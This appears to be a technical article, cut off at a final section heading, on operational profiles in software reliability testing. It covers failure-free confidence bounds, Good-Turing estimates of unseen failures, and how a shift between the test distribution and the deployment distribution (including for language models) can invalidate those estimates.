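# Mismatch between test-time operational profiles and deployment distributions

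## Test profiles, operational profiles and the estimate of unseen failures

Before a safety system, a vehicle or a chatbot goes into service, its developers want to know how often it will fail. They can test it on situations picked at random, in roughly the proportions in which users will produce them, and count the failures. Engineers call this statistical testing or operational testing. Unlike testing on hand-picked difficult cases, it lets them estimate the probability of failure, including failures that no test has yet shown. But the estimate applies only to the distribution from which the test cases were drawn. A system in use encounters a different distribution, and if the difference is large, the estimate can be badly wrong even though every test ran correctly.

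A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must respond. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a safe shutdown. For a driverless car, a demand might be one journey. For a language model, it might be one prompt, or a whole conversation if the task takes several turns.

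The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands and operating conditions in real use. The *test profile* is the probability distribution from which the testers drew their cases, whether they built it from field records, a simulator or informed guesswork. The *deployment distribution* is the operational profile of the period after release. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated profile.

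A program that always does the same thing with the same input can still have a probability of failure, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make it fail or when users will supply them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make this argument in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, in reply to software experts they remember rejecting such probabilities because programs are deterministic.

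### Reliability as a property of a program and its use

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the pfd of a deterministic program as a sum over every possible demand: 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it does not, times the probability of that demand. Real systems have far too many possible demands for this, so testers group them into classes, as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) does with its "subdomains". The sum then becomes

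pfd = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₖθₖ

where pᵢ is the probability that a demand belongs to class i, and θᵢ is the probability that the system fails on a demand from that class. The users determine the p's.

Consider an invented accounting program with two users, a shopkeeper and an exporter, who run identical copies.

| Class of demand | Chance of failure | Shopkeeper's share of demands | Exporter's share of demands |
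|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice | 0.0001 | 90% | 50% |
| Printing a monthly report | 0.001 | 9.9% | 30% |
| Converting a currency | 0.02 | 0.1% | 20% |
| **pfd** | | **0.00021** | **0.00435** |

The shopkeeper sees a failure about once in 4,800 demands and the exporter about once in 230. Neither figure is *the* reliability of the program. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, make the same point about operating systems, whose profiles differ so much between users that their reliabilities do too. Zhao has a more recent case. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the first set nine times in ten would get about 87% right answers, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%. (These mixes are illustrative,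 as were the ones behind Zhao's example; nobody measured them in real users.)

Each θ is an average over the demands in its class, so it also depends on the mix of those demands, not just on the program. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta language model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If a class includes all those formats, its θ depends on how often people use each one.

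The sum also explains why a count of bugs is a poor guide to reliability. Strigini and Littlewood define the *size* of a fault as the probability that it makes the software fail on a randomly chosen case, and sizes vary enormously. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. Testers looking for bugs are right to favour unusual and difficult cases, but they can't infer a failure probability from the number of bugs they find unless they know how the frequency of each test case compares with its frequency in use.

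### The bound after failure-free tests

Suppose a system passes N tests without a single failure. How large could its pfd still be? Write q for the pfd. The system survives one random demand with probability 1 − q, and N independent demands with probability (1 − q)^N. If q were large, a clean run of N tests would be very unlikely. The testers choose a small probability α that they are willing to treat as "too unlikely", and solve

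(1 − q)^N = α

for q. The solution is an upper confidence bound on the pfd at level 1 − α.

For a reactor protection system that had to achieve a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, q is 0.001 and α is 0.01. This gives N = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9, so the system needs 4,603 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Wright give this figure and report that the utility in their case settled on 5,000. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all pfd values between 0 and 1 as equally likely requires one fewer, 4,602. For small q, the equation reduces to a rule of thumb of about 3/q failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/q for 99%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates this rule. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million demands with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million failure-free demands.

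The two calculations give the same number, but the 99% means something different in each. In the classical version, it is the share of bounds computed this way that will lie above the true pfd. In the Bayesian version, it is the probability that this particular system's pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright warn against then treating the pfd as equal to 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1% probability that the pfd lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 (certain failure), and the bound does not show where in that range it would be.

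### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimator

Tests of a complicated system usually reveal several types of failure, and the developers want to know the *missing mass*, which is the total probability, under a stated distribution, of all types not seen in the sample. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, illustrate it with four letters, a, b, c and d. If three random draws give b, c, b, the missing mass is the probability of a plus the probability of d.

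Nobody can compute that sum directly, because it involves the probabilities of types that have not appeared. The *Good-Turing estimator* estimates it from the sample alone by dividing n₁, the number of types seen exactly once, by the sample size N. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing to estimate the chance that the next automatically generated input will reveal something new.

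Types seen only once carry information about types never seen. Suppose a tester hides one of the N results and checks whether its type appears among the other N − 1. The hidden result is of a new type only if that type appeared once in the full sample, so hiding each result in turn gives n₁ new types in N tries. Predicting a hidden result from the other N − 1 is much like predicting the next demand from all N, so n₁/N estimates the probability that the next demand will be of a new type.

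A type with probability r appears exactly once in N draws with probability N·r·(1 − r)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves r·(1 − r)^(N−1), which is the probability of the type times the chance that N − 1 draws all miss it. Summed over all types, this gives the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the estimator is therefore exactly right on average for a sample with one draw deleted. For the full sample, its average error is at most 1/N. The estimator is useless for tiny samples, and *Forking* (2026) points out that it always equals 1 after a single draw.

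In a hypothetical campaign of 2,000 tests, 35 fail. Three types of failure account for 14, 8 and 3 of these, two types appear twice each, and six types appear once each. The estimated pfd is 35/2,000, or 1.75%, and the estimated missing mass is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If the developers fixed all eleven known types without breaking anything else, they should expect a remaining pfd of about 0.3%.

With these counts, a formula for the mean squared error derived by Rajaraman and colleagues implies a typical error of about 0.16 percentage points in the 0.3% estimate. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one from McAllester and Ortiz, under which the estimate lies within 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that margin is more than 11 percentage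 points, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.3%.

Some users of the estimator overstate what it guarantees. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) presents n₁/N as a conservative limit on the risk to users. In the paper's simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 0.293 against a true missing mass of 0.277, but it reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of runs. It is therefore an upper bound on average, but not reliably in a single campaign. The problem is clearest when a campaign finds no failures, because n₁ is then zero and so is the estimate. The failure-free bound is more useful in that case, since 2,000 tests without a failure support a pfd below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

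The types can also be things other than failures. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, count facts in a language model's training text, and Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, count the situations in which a machine-learning system has to work. The result depends on which cases are counted as the same type. When Pal and colleagues divided 14 physical activities further by the tilt of a motion sensor and the intensity of movement, they got 78 observed states, and the share of probability in thinly covered states rose.

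### What both results assume

The failure-free bound and the Good-Turing estimator depend on the same four assumptions: the tests are independent draws from one distribution, a reliable judge recognises every failure, the system does not change, and future demands come from the same distribution as the tests.

Independence is plausible for a reactor protection system because, as Littlewood and Wright argue, its demands come far apart in time and the system keeps no memory of the previous demand after a restart. It is much less plausible for software that runs continuously. Ladkin mentions that even a fresh boot of Linux does not begin from a fixed state, because the kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared as a source of randomness. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that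 in the worst case, ignoring even a very slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

The *oracle*, which judges whether a run failed, may be a specification, an automatic check or a person. It can miss failures, and one failure can hide another. Good-Turing estimation also needs accurate counts of how often each defect was seen. Public bug archives don't provide these counts, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge, because people file most defects once, however many users run into them. Almost every defect in such an archive would count as "seen once", so the estimated missing mass would be close to 1.

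The assumption that the system stays unchanged is broken by every repair and by every update to a language model's weights, its standing instructions or the documents it can look up. Littlewood and Wright would not simply restart the count of failure-free demands after a repair, because an early failure is evidence that the software is less reliable. They calculate that a system that fails on its 1,000th demand should then pass 5,635 demands without failure, compared with the original target of 4,602.

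The remaining question is whether future demands match past ones. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas write that their method needs no operational profile. In a sense this is true, since nobody has to write one down, but the sampling supplies the profile because they require each report to come from a genuine encounter by a member of the user population. When the same formula is applied to a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on many machine-generated inputs, the result describes the fuzzer's random generator, as they stress. Pal and colleagues compute their measure entirely before deployment and present it as a share of deployment probability, but for one of their data sets, the sample that represents deployment consists of recordings from two people.

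A small mismatch between profiles can invalidate a reliability estimate. Ladkin describes critical software with a maintenance mode in which the normal function routinely fails. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination never occurs in the operating history. A new customer's inputs match the history except that they occasionally include this combination, so the software occasionally fails, however good its record. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) accordingly treats a confidence bound as specific to one operational profile. Running more tests from the wrong profile narrows the uncertainty but leaves the estimate wrong. Independence, judgement and change each have a large literature. Work on profile mismatch studies failures of the last assumption, when demands after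 release do not follow the distribution that produced the tests.

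## How an operational profile is built

Testers who want to draw cases in the proportions of real use first have to find out or guess those proportions. The best-known procedure comes from telephone engineering. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993), then at AT&T Bell Labs, starts with the organisations that buy a system and works down to the tasks the program carries out. An invented example, a loans system for libraries, shows the five steps.

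1. List the types of customer and estimate each type's share of all demands. Here public libraries make 60% of the demands and universities 40%.
2. List the types of user within each customer type. In public libraries, readers make 70% of the demands and staff 30%. In universities the split is 90% to 10%. Readers therefore make 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78% of all demands, and staff make 22%.
3. List the system modes, which are conditions of running in which the pattern of use differs enough to need its own figures. The library system has an online mode and a reduced offline mode for network failures. Only staff can use the offline mode, and they make 5% of their demands in it.
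4. List the functions, which are tasks as the users see them. Readers search the catalogue (80%) or renew a loan (20%). Staff who are online lend books (90%) or add new ones (10%), and offline they can only lend.
5. Translate the functions into operations, which are tasks as the program carries them out. One function can become several operations if it runs different code in different circumstances. In 5% of renewals another reader has reserved the book, and the program has a separate routine for that.

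Multiplying the shares along each branch gives the profile.

| Operation | Calculation | Probability | Share of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue | 0.78 × 0.8 | 0.6240 | 624 |
| Lend a book, online | 0.22 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.1881 | 188 |
| Renew an unreserved book | 0.78 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 0.1482 | 148 |
| Add a new book | 0.22 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.0209 | 21 |
| Lend a book, offline | 0.22 × 0.05 | 0.0110 | 11 |
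| Renew a reserved book | 0.78 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.0078 | 8 |

The calculation assumes that readers in public libraries and universities use the system in the same way. If students renew more often, the tester has to keep separate figures for the two groups at every later step.

Listing operations by the people who start them can miss those that no person starts, so *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), one of Musa's teaching slides, also includes external systems and the system itself as initiators. Its example is Fone Follower, a disguised AT&T product that forwards a subscriber's calls to wherever the subscriber plans to be. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives the whole profile, which has only eleven operations. The most common is a voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager, with a probability of 0.18. Fax calls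 have a probability of 0.15, so the testers gave them 15% of the test cases. The probability is 0.0005 for adding a subscriber and 0.000001 for recovering from a hardware failure.

With a probability that small, 10,000 randomly drawn tests would have about a 1% chance of including a recovery. Yet Strigini and Littlewood point out that experience leads engineers to expect trouble in recovery code in particular. Musa allocates tests by how critical an operation is as well as how often it occurs. Strigini and Littlewood would set a separate, stricter reliability target for such a function and run as many tests of it as that target requires.

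Building the profile takes more effort than any other part of this kind of testing. Musa, cited by Strigini and Littlewood, estimates that it takes between one person-week and one person-year. He puts it at about two person-months for an 18-month project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code, or roughly 1% of the developers' time. On his largest project, which had a thousand developers and several large profiles, one person worked on the profiles full time.

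An operational profile is worth building when use is concentrated in a few operations. In International DEFINITY, an AT&T telephone system, 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. The testers worked on the most-used operations first, and reliability improved faster. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, although AT&T had introduced other quality measures at the same time, so the drop can't be credited to the profile alone. In his 1993 article, Musa also argued that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will already have had the most tests.

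### From a list of operations to test cases

Besides a probability for each operation, the tester needs a value for every input in each test case, and these values depend on each other. Suppose, as in an example from Strigini and Littlewood, that 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A generator that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men. The tester therefore needs the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of values.

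Possible combinations in the wrong proportions are harder to notice than impossible patients. In another of their examples, one command makes up 20% of a spacecraft's commands during ascent and 90% in orbit. If each phase accounts for half of all commands, the command's overall share is 55%. A generator that uses only the overall share would issue the command nearly three times as often as it should during ascent, and a tester who checked only that share would find nothing wrong.

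Some systems also store information that later inputs depend on. A telephone switch keeps track of busy lines and bills, and every call changes that record. Calls also cause further calls, because someone who has just heard a piece of news may ring a third person. For such a system, a test case has to be a whole sequence of inputs, which Strigini and Littlewood call a *trajectory*, with realistic timing as well as realistic values. Long sequences reproduce the effects of earlier inputs faithfully, but testers can run only a few of them, and those few might all come from the same easy kind of mission. Testers of a switch usually justify shorter sequences by arguing that one call hardly affects another much later. Whether this is true depends on how the switch works, so they should check it against the design.

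The most direct way for testers to produce input sequences is to record them. If a plant already has a control system, engineers can feed the new software the same sensor readings and compare its outputs with those of the old system. They don't have to describe the profile, because the recording is a sample from it, and the old system's outputs serve as the standard for correctness. But recordings contain few rare events, so a plant that has needed ten emergency shutdowns supplies only ten realistic shutdown tests. And if the new software controls the plant differently, the plant will move into states that the recording doesn't contain. Replays of recorded conversations with language models have the same problem.

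A simulator reacts to the software as it runs. In a simulated missile flight, the missile responds to each steering command according to the laws of ballistics, while the simulator adds wind and turbulence at measured frequencies. The risk is that the simulator differs from the real world in a way that affects the program. Strigini and Littlewood describe a simulator that runs slower than real time. Messages then arrive further apart, so the software usually finds one message waiting where in real use it would find several and have to choose between them. The routine that chooses gets too little testing, even though each message is realistic.

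Where a full simulation would take too many resources, a *Markov chain* can generate plausible sequences. It is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. For a text editor, the states might be typing, searching, deleting and spell-checking. In a made-up example, a person who has just searched types next with probability 0.6 and deletes with probability 0.3. The chain assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, which is often too simple. A driver with the brake pedal fully down may be waiting at a traffic light or trying to avoid a crash, and the likely next moves are very different in the two situations. The tester can split "brake fully down" into two states, but after enough splits the chain is as complicated as the simulator it was meant to replace.

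### Three sources of error

Strigini and Littlewood trace the difference between a test campaign and real use to wrong knowledge, simplified description and finite sampling. Wrong knowledge means the tester is mistaken about what users do. In the library example, somebody had to supply the 5% figure for offline use, and before release there may be no data to support it. Simplified description occurs when the tester turns knowledge into a generator, for instance by using a Markov chain or treating two related inputs as independent. Finite sampling means that a limited number of tests, even from a perfect generator, will not include every kind of case in exactly its proper proportion.

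Only the last of these, sampling error, shrinks as the number of tests grows, and testers can also reduce it by choosing how to allocate the tests. Suppose a controller behaves quite differently in a narrow range of temperatures that occurs 1% of the time. A random sample of 100 tests has a 37% chance of missing that range, so the tester may instead reserve exactly one test in a hundred for it.

Even when tests match the operational profile, the failure estimate can mislead. In Strigini and Littlewood's calculation, a program fails on one in ten demands in a region that receives 1% of all demands, and never elsewhere, so its true probability of failure on demand is 1 in 1,000. A campaign of 1,000 tests with ten in that region has a 35% chance of showing no failures and a 26% chance of showing two or more. Putting 100 tests there would produce about ten failures and a much steadier estimate,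 provided the tester then weights the result by the region's real share of demands. The tester would also need to know beforehand which region is dangerous. Strigini and Littlewood are wary of hunches about this because research has shown that many popular indicators of risky code are misleading.

Standard statistical tests can compare the generated cases with the distribution the tester intended. They will catch a faulty random-number generator, but they cannot show that the tester intended the right distribution. Developers need records from actual use to check that, and even these give no definitive measure of a profile's accuracy.

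In theory, a wrong profile can make the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) anything from 0 to 1. Experiments have measured much smaller effects in some cases, and how much error is tolerable depends on the claim. If a wrong profile shifts the estimated pfd by 1 in 100,000, the error is only 1% of a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000, but it is ten times a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000,000 and makes that claim worthless.

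### Average users and new features

A product with many users has many operational profiles. Averaging them simplifies testing, but the measured reliability may not be what any user experiences. In the accounting example, the shopkeeper's pfd was 0.00021 and the exporter's was 0.00435. If they make equally many demands, the average profile has about 10% currency conversions, which matches neither customer, and a pfd of 0.00228, or one failure in about 440 demands.

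The choice of profile depends on who will use it. A manufacturer that wants to predict its total repair bill needs only the average profile across its customers. A regulator licensing a particular nuclear plant needs that plant's own profile, and Strigini and Littlewood call the average useless for this purpose. A buyer who resembles none of the existing customers might reasonably look at the worst of their profiles.

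Profiles also change when the product does. A new feature has no history of use, so its probability of use is a guess, and people adopt features in ways that designers did not foresee. The new feature also changes how often people use the old ones. If the library system began to renew loans automatically, readers would seldom renew by hand, and a much larger share of the remaining manual renewals would be for reserved books. The failure rate per manual renewal could then be several times higher, even though the code for it had not changed.

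In a safety-critical system, a change to a convenience function could alter the demands on an unchanged safety function. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that engineers may sometimes have to treat even minor changes as creating new software with a new profile. Prototypes only partly solve this problem, because if a convenient function is still missing or awkward in the prototype, people won't use it, and the developers will underestimate its use in the finished product.

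### What a profile for a language model contains

Fone Follower's designers built it with eleven operations, so testers could take the list from the design. A language model accepts any text, so testers have to devise the list themselves. Other machine-learning systems have a milder form of this problem. For an image classifier, testers need the distribution of the images it will receive. For a driverless car, they need probabilities for routes, weather, traffic and other drivers' behaviour within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to operate. They need to know how often each scenario occurs as well as which scenarios are possible.

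For language models, Zhao lists what people want done, the languages they use, their expertise, the conversation history, the types of document involved and the conditions under which the model retrieves information. His example is a customer-support model that reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, then answers questions about bills. Each demand on the model is a complete conversation, which begins with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, gives up, reaches a limit on the number of turns or is passed to a person.

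The parts of such a profile interact, so separate percentages for each part are not enough. For example, customers who write in one language may mostly ask about one product. Earlier answers also influence later questions, which makes a conversation a trajectory in Strigini and Littlewood's sense. The profile should include documents as well, because a confusing new refund policy makes the model's task harder even if customers ask the same questions as before. The support model in Zhao's example cannot act on accounts, but a model that could would also need a profile of its tools, including how often a payment system is slow or returns an error.

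The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty kinds of request, ten languages, five lengths of conversation and ten types of document make 10,000 combinations. The 4,603 tests in the reactor example could cover fewer than half of them. Testers can group combinations together, but this obscures differences in how often the model fails within each group. For small groups of users, Zhao suggests statistical models that also use data from similar groups. Where testers can't justify an exact frequency, he would state a range of plausible profiles, an approach he takes partly from HIP-LLM, an earlier framework for estimating the reliability of language models.

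Because accuracy can depend heavily on wording, Zhao describes use at two levels: how often a demand occurs, and how often people word it in each particular way. Automatic paraphrases don't provide the second frequency. A tester has to establish that a paraphrase makes the same request and that real users write that way, and a high semantic similarity score proves neither. If the test prompts are already a fair sample of what users type, they include this variation, and the tester should not add it again.

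Usage logs are the natural source of data for an operational profile, but they are incomplete. Rare but important tasks may appear a few times at most. Privacy rules limit what a company can keep or link to a particular user. Only some users give feedback, so the recorded complaints are a poor sample of the failures. Logs also cover only people who used the existing service. Someone who tried the model in Welsh, got a bad answer and never returned contributes one conversation, even if she would use a better version often.

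A public benchmark is an even weaker substitute. Its designers choose tasks for their difficulty, variety or ease of marking, not for how often they come up in use. A benchmark with equal numbers of questions on fifty subjects would be a profile only for someone who asked about each subject equally often. Zhao does not rule out benchmarks as evidence of reliability, but asks for a justified link between how the questions were sampled and how a stated group of users will produce them, and for a definition of failure that fits those users' needs.

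### Finding faults and estimating reliability

In Zhao's view, many benchmarks resemble tests for finding faults. He compares testing to find faults and testing to assess ordinary performance to two parts of learning to drive. An instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to know how the pupil drives under ordinary conditions. The share of hill starts a pupil fails during lessons is therefore a poor estimate of the pupil's accident rate.

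The 5,000-year faults in Adams's IBM study show how much the two purposes can differ. If a laboratory runs 100 machines for a year on a faithful copy of customers' work, a fault that surfaces every five years will appear about 20 times, while a given 5,000-year fault has a 2% chance of appearing. A tester who reads the code and tries extreme values might find the rarer fault in an afternoon. No single customer would notice the repair, but the maker of a widely sold product has some reason to care, because 5,000 installations accumulate 5,000 years of use in one year.

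Testing in proportion to use finds faults with a probability that matches their contribution to failure. Strigini and Littlewood argue that no other kind of testing has this property. They do not conclude that testing this way is always more efficient for improving a program, since a skilled tester with a good idea of where the large faults lie may do better. Their strongest example in favor of testing in proportion to use is a fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The fault had a more than 1 in 100 chance of occurring on each mission, so 300 realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

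Little experimental evidence exists on the two approaches. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center compared three ways of developing software and found that the two that used statistical testing for acceptance took about half as much testing effort as the traditional one. However, it tried each method on only two projects, and the methods also differed in other ways.

Most developers need both tests drawn from the operational profile and hand-picked tests, but combining the results is difficult. Strigini and Littlewood's rule is to exclude hand-picked cases from the count used to estimate reliability. Testers worried about small errors in the profile can include the hand-picked cases that failed but not those that passed, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

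## What happens to a missing-mass estimate when the profile changes

Suppose a company sells a program that reads scanned invoices and enters the amounts in customers' accounts, and its testers draw a random sample of 10,000 from domestic customers' invoices. The program misreads 500 of them. The testers sort these errors by cause and find five causes that occur exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the developers remove every cause they have seen, they should expect the program to misread about one invoice in 2,000.

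The program also misreads every invoice with amounts in two currencies. Only one domestic invoice in 100,000 is like this, and none appeared in the tests. After release, exporters start buying the program, and the share rises to one invoice in 100.

### The missing mass under two profiles

Let pᵢ be the probability that a random test demand produces failure type i, and let p′ᵢ be the same probability for a random demand after release. A campaign of N independent tests fails to reveal type i with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. This depends only on the test profile, because only the tests had a chance to reveal the type. If the type stays unseen, it adds pᵢ to the missing mass under the test profile and p′ᵢ to the missing mass under the deployment distribution. Summing over all types gives

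expected test missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

expected deployment missing mass = Σ p′ᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian's *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2017) gives the formula for the test missing mass. Changing the weight on each type gives the deployment formula, provided the system stays the same.

For the two-currency error, the figures are as follows.

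| | Under the test profile | Under the deployment distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per demand | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Probability that 10,000 tests miss it | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Expected addition to the missing mass | 0.000009 | 0.009 |

On average, this one error adds 18 times as much to the deployment missing mass as the testers estimated for all unseen errors combined. In the campaign described here, the tests missed the error, so it adds the full 0.01.

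The Good-Turing estimator estimates the test missing mass. Each type adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) to the estimator's average value, where the factor pᵢ comes from the type's single sighting during testing. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) explains that the estimator has to hide one result at a time because the share of the full sample that belongs to unseen types is always zero. Each hidden result stands in for a new demand but is itself a test demand.

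Better estimators built from the same counts don't correct for a change of profile. Lee and Böhme (2024) write the expected missing mass as a series in the expected numbers of types seen once, twice and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially with the sample size. Good-Turing is the first term. If three causes of error had appeared twice in the invoice tests, the next term would lower the estimate by only 0.00000006. Lee and Böhme also used a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations of the counts, and found some with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. But every term in the series consists of powers of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, and none includes the deployment probabilities, so these refinements improve only the estimate for the test profile.

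No formula based on the test counts alone can be accurate for every deployment. Suppose the company might keep only its domestic customers or add the exporters. The 10,000 test results would be identical in both cases, but the missing mass would be about 0.0005 in one and about 0.0105 in the other. A formula that uses only the counts gives the same estimate for both, so in at least one case it will be off by 0.005 or more, which is ten times the original estimate. For a better estimate, the testers need information about deployment, such as the *density ratio* of each type (its probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing), which they could use to reweight the counts.

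More testing eventually helps, but slowly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that, if the testers label every failure correctly, the probability that a new draw from the test profile is an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to the deployment missing mass, except for types with zero test probability, but how fast it shrinks depends on how often the tests produce each type. The testers would need about 300,000 domestic invoices for a 95% chance of seeing the two-currency error, compared with 299 invoices after release.

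The types that matter here have test probabilities of around 1/N or less. An error with a test probability of 0.001 would go unseen in only about one in 22,000 campaigns of 10,000 tests. Even if half of all invoices after release triggered it, it would add only about 0.00002 to the expected deployment missing mass. A profile change can also reduce the missing mass, since users may rarely or never do the unusual things not yet covered by the tests.

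### How far the missing mass can move

Once a test campaign is over, the unseen types form a fixed set. The test missing mass is the probability of that set under the test profile, and the deployment missing mass is its probability under the deployment distribution. Any limit on how much an event's probability can differ between the two distributions therefore also limits how much the missing mass can change. The three bounds below follow from standard inequalities.

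*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so the missing mass can increase by at most this distance when the profile changes. With a distance of 0.01, a test missing mass of 0.0005 can become at most 0.0105. The exporters bring the invoice program very close to its limit. If all other kinds of invoice keep their relative proportions, the distance between the two profiles is 0.00999, so the deployment missing mass can be at most 0.01049. If the estimate of 0.0005 was exactly right for the tests, the deployment missing mass is 0.010485.

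A limit on the density ratio multiplies the missing mass instead. If no type is more than three times as common in deployment as in testing, 0.0005 can become at most 0.0015. This guarantee is strong, but it requires a demanding assumption about types that nobody has seen. The two-currency error has a density ratio of 1,000, so the bound for the invoice program is 0.5, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The actual multiplier is the average ratio across the unseen types, weighted by their test probabilities, and here it is about 21.

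*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measured in nats, is the average of the natural logarithm of the density ratio over deployment demands. Grouping demands into "seen" and "unseen" cannot increase it. If the unseen set has probability q in testing and q′ in deployment, a divergence of at most D therefore implies

q′ ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

The same limit on divergence allows much larger relative changes in the probabilities of rare events than of common ones. With D = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.72, less than one and a half times its original value, while a probability of 0.0001 can rise to about 0.023, more than 200 times its original value. The arrival of the exporters corresponds to a divergence of only 0.059.

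The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the divergence of the test profile from the deployment profile, which is an average over test demands, the probability of the same event could rise from 0.0001 in testing to about 0.096 in deployment. Test demands hardly ever belong to the unseen set, so the average gives that set almost no weight.

The next table shows the largest deployment missing mass that each limit allows as testing continues and the test missing mass shrinks.

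| Test missing mass | Total variation distance at most 0.01 | Density ratio at most 3 | Divergence of deployment from test at most 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 0.0015 | 0.032 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0003 | 0.023 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

Only the density-ratio bound improves in proportion to the testing. The total variation bound cannot fall below 0.01, however many tests the developers run. The divergence bound keeps falling, but reducing the test missing mass by a factor of 50 only halves it.

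All three bounds use the true test missing mass, which the testers have only estimated. With five causes seen once and three seen twice, the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues implies a typical error of about 0.0003. This error is small compared with an added 0.01, but a density-ratio bound multiplies it along with the estimate. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, prove that no estimator can guarantee any given relative accuracy for the missing mass across all distributions, even when the profile stays the same. For any estimator, some distribution makes a large relative error almost certain. Guaranteeing relative accuracy requires assumptions about how quickly the probabilities of rare types fall off, and testers can't easily check those assumptions for failures they have never seen.

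### Shifts that average performance does not reveal

The invoice program read 95% of the test invoices correctly. With the exporters as customers and no repairs, it reads about 94.05% correctly, even though the missing mass has grown by a factor of 21. A team that checked 1,000 invoices after release would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so it could easily attribute the drop to chance.

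Both changes come from the same shift of about one percentage point of probability. Total variation distance limits the change in accuracy just as it limits the change in missing mass, because accuracy is also the probability of an event. A one-point change is small relative to an accuracy of 95%, but it increases a missing mass of 0.05% about twentyfold. The effect is more obvious after the developers repair the known errors, because they then expect the program to misread 0.05% of invoices and it misreads just over 1%. Almost all the remaining failures come from a type of invoice that hardly affected the test results.

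Accuracy can also fall sharply while the missing mass decreases. Suppose the program misreads every faint scan, and faint scans make up 1% of the test invoices. The testers will certainly have seen this error. If a new customer with an old scanner raises the share to 20%, accuracy falls from 95% to about 77%. The other invoices, including those that would trigger unseen errors, then make up a smaller share of the total, so the missing mass falls from 0.0005 to about 0.0004. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an estimate of unseen failures still holds, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the estimate was too low.

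### Fuzzing and the next generated input

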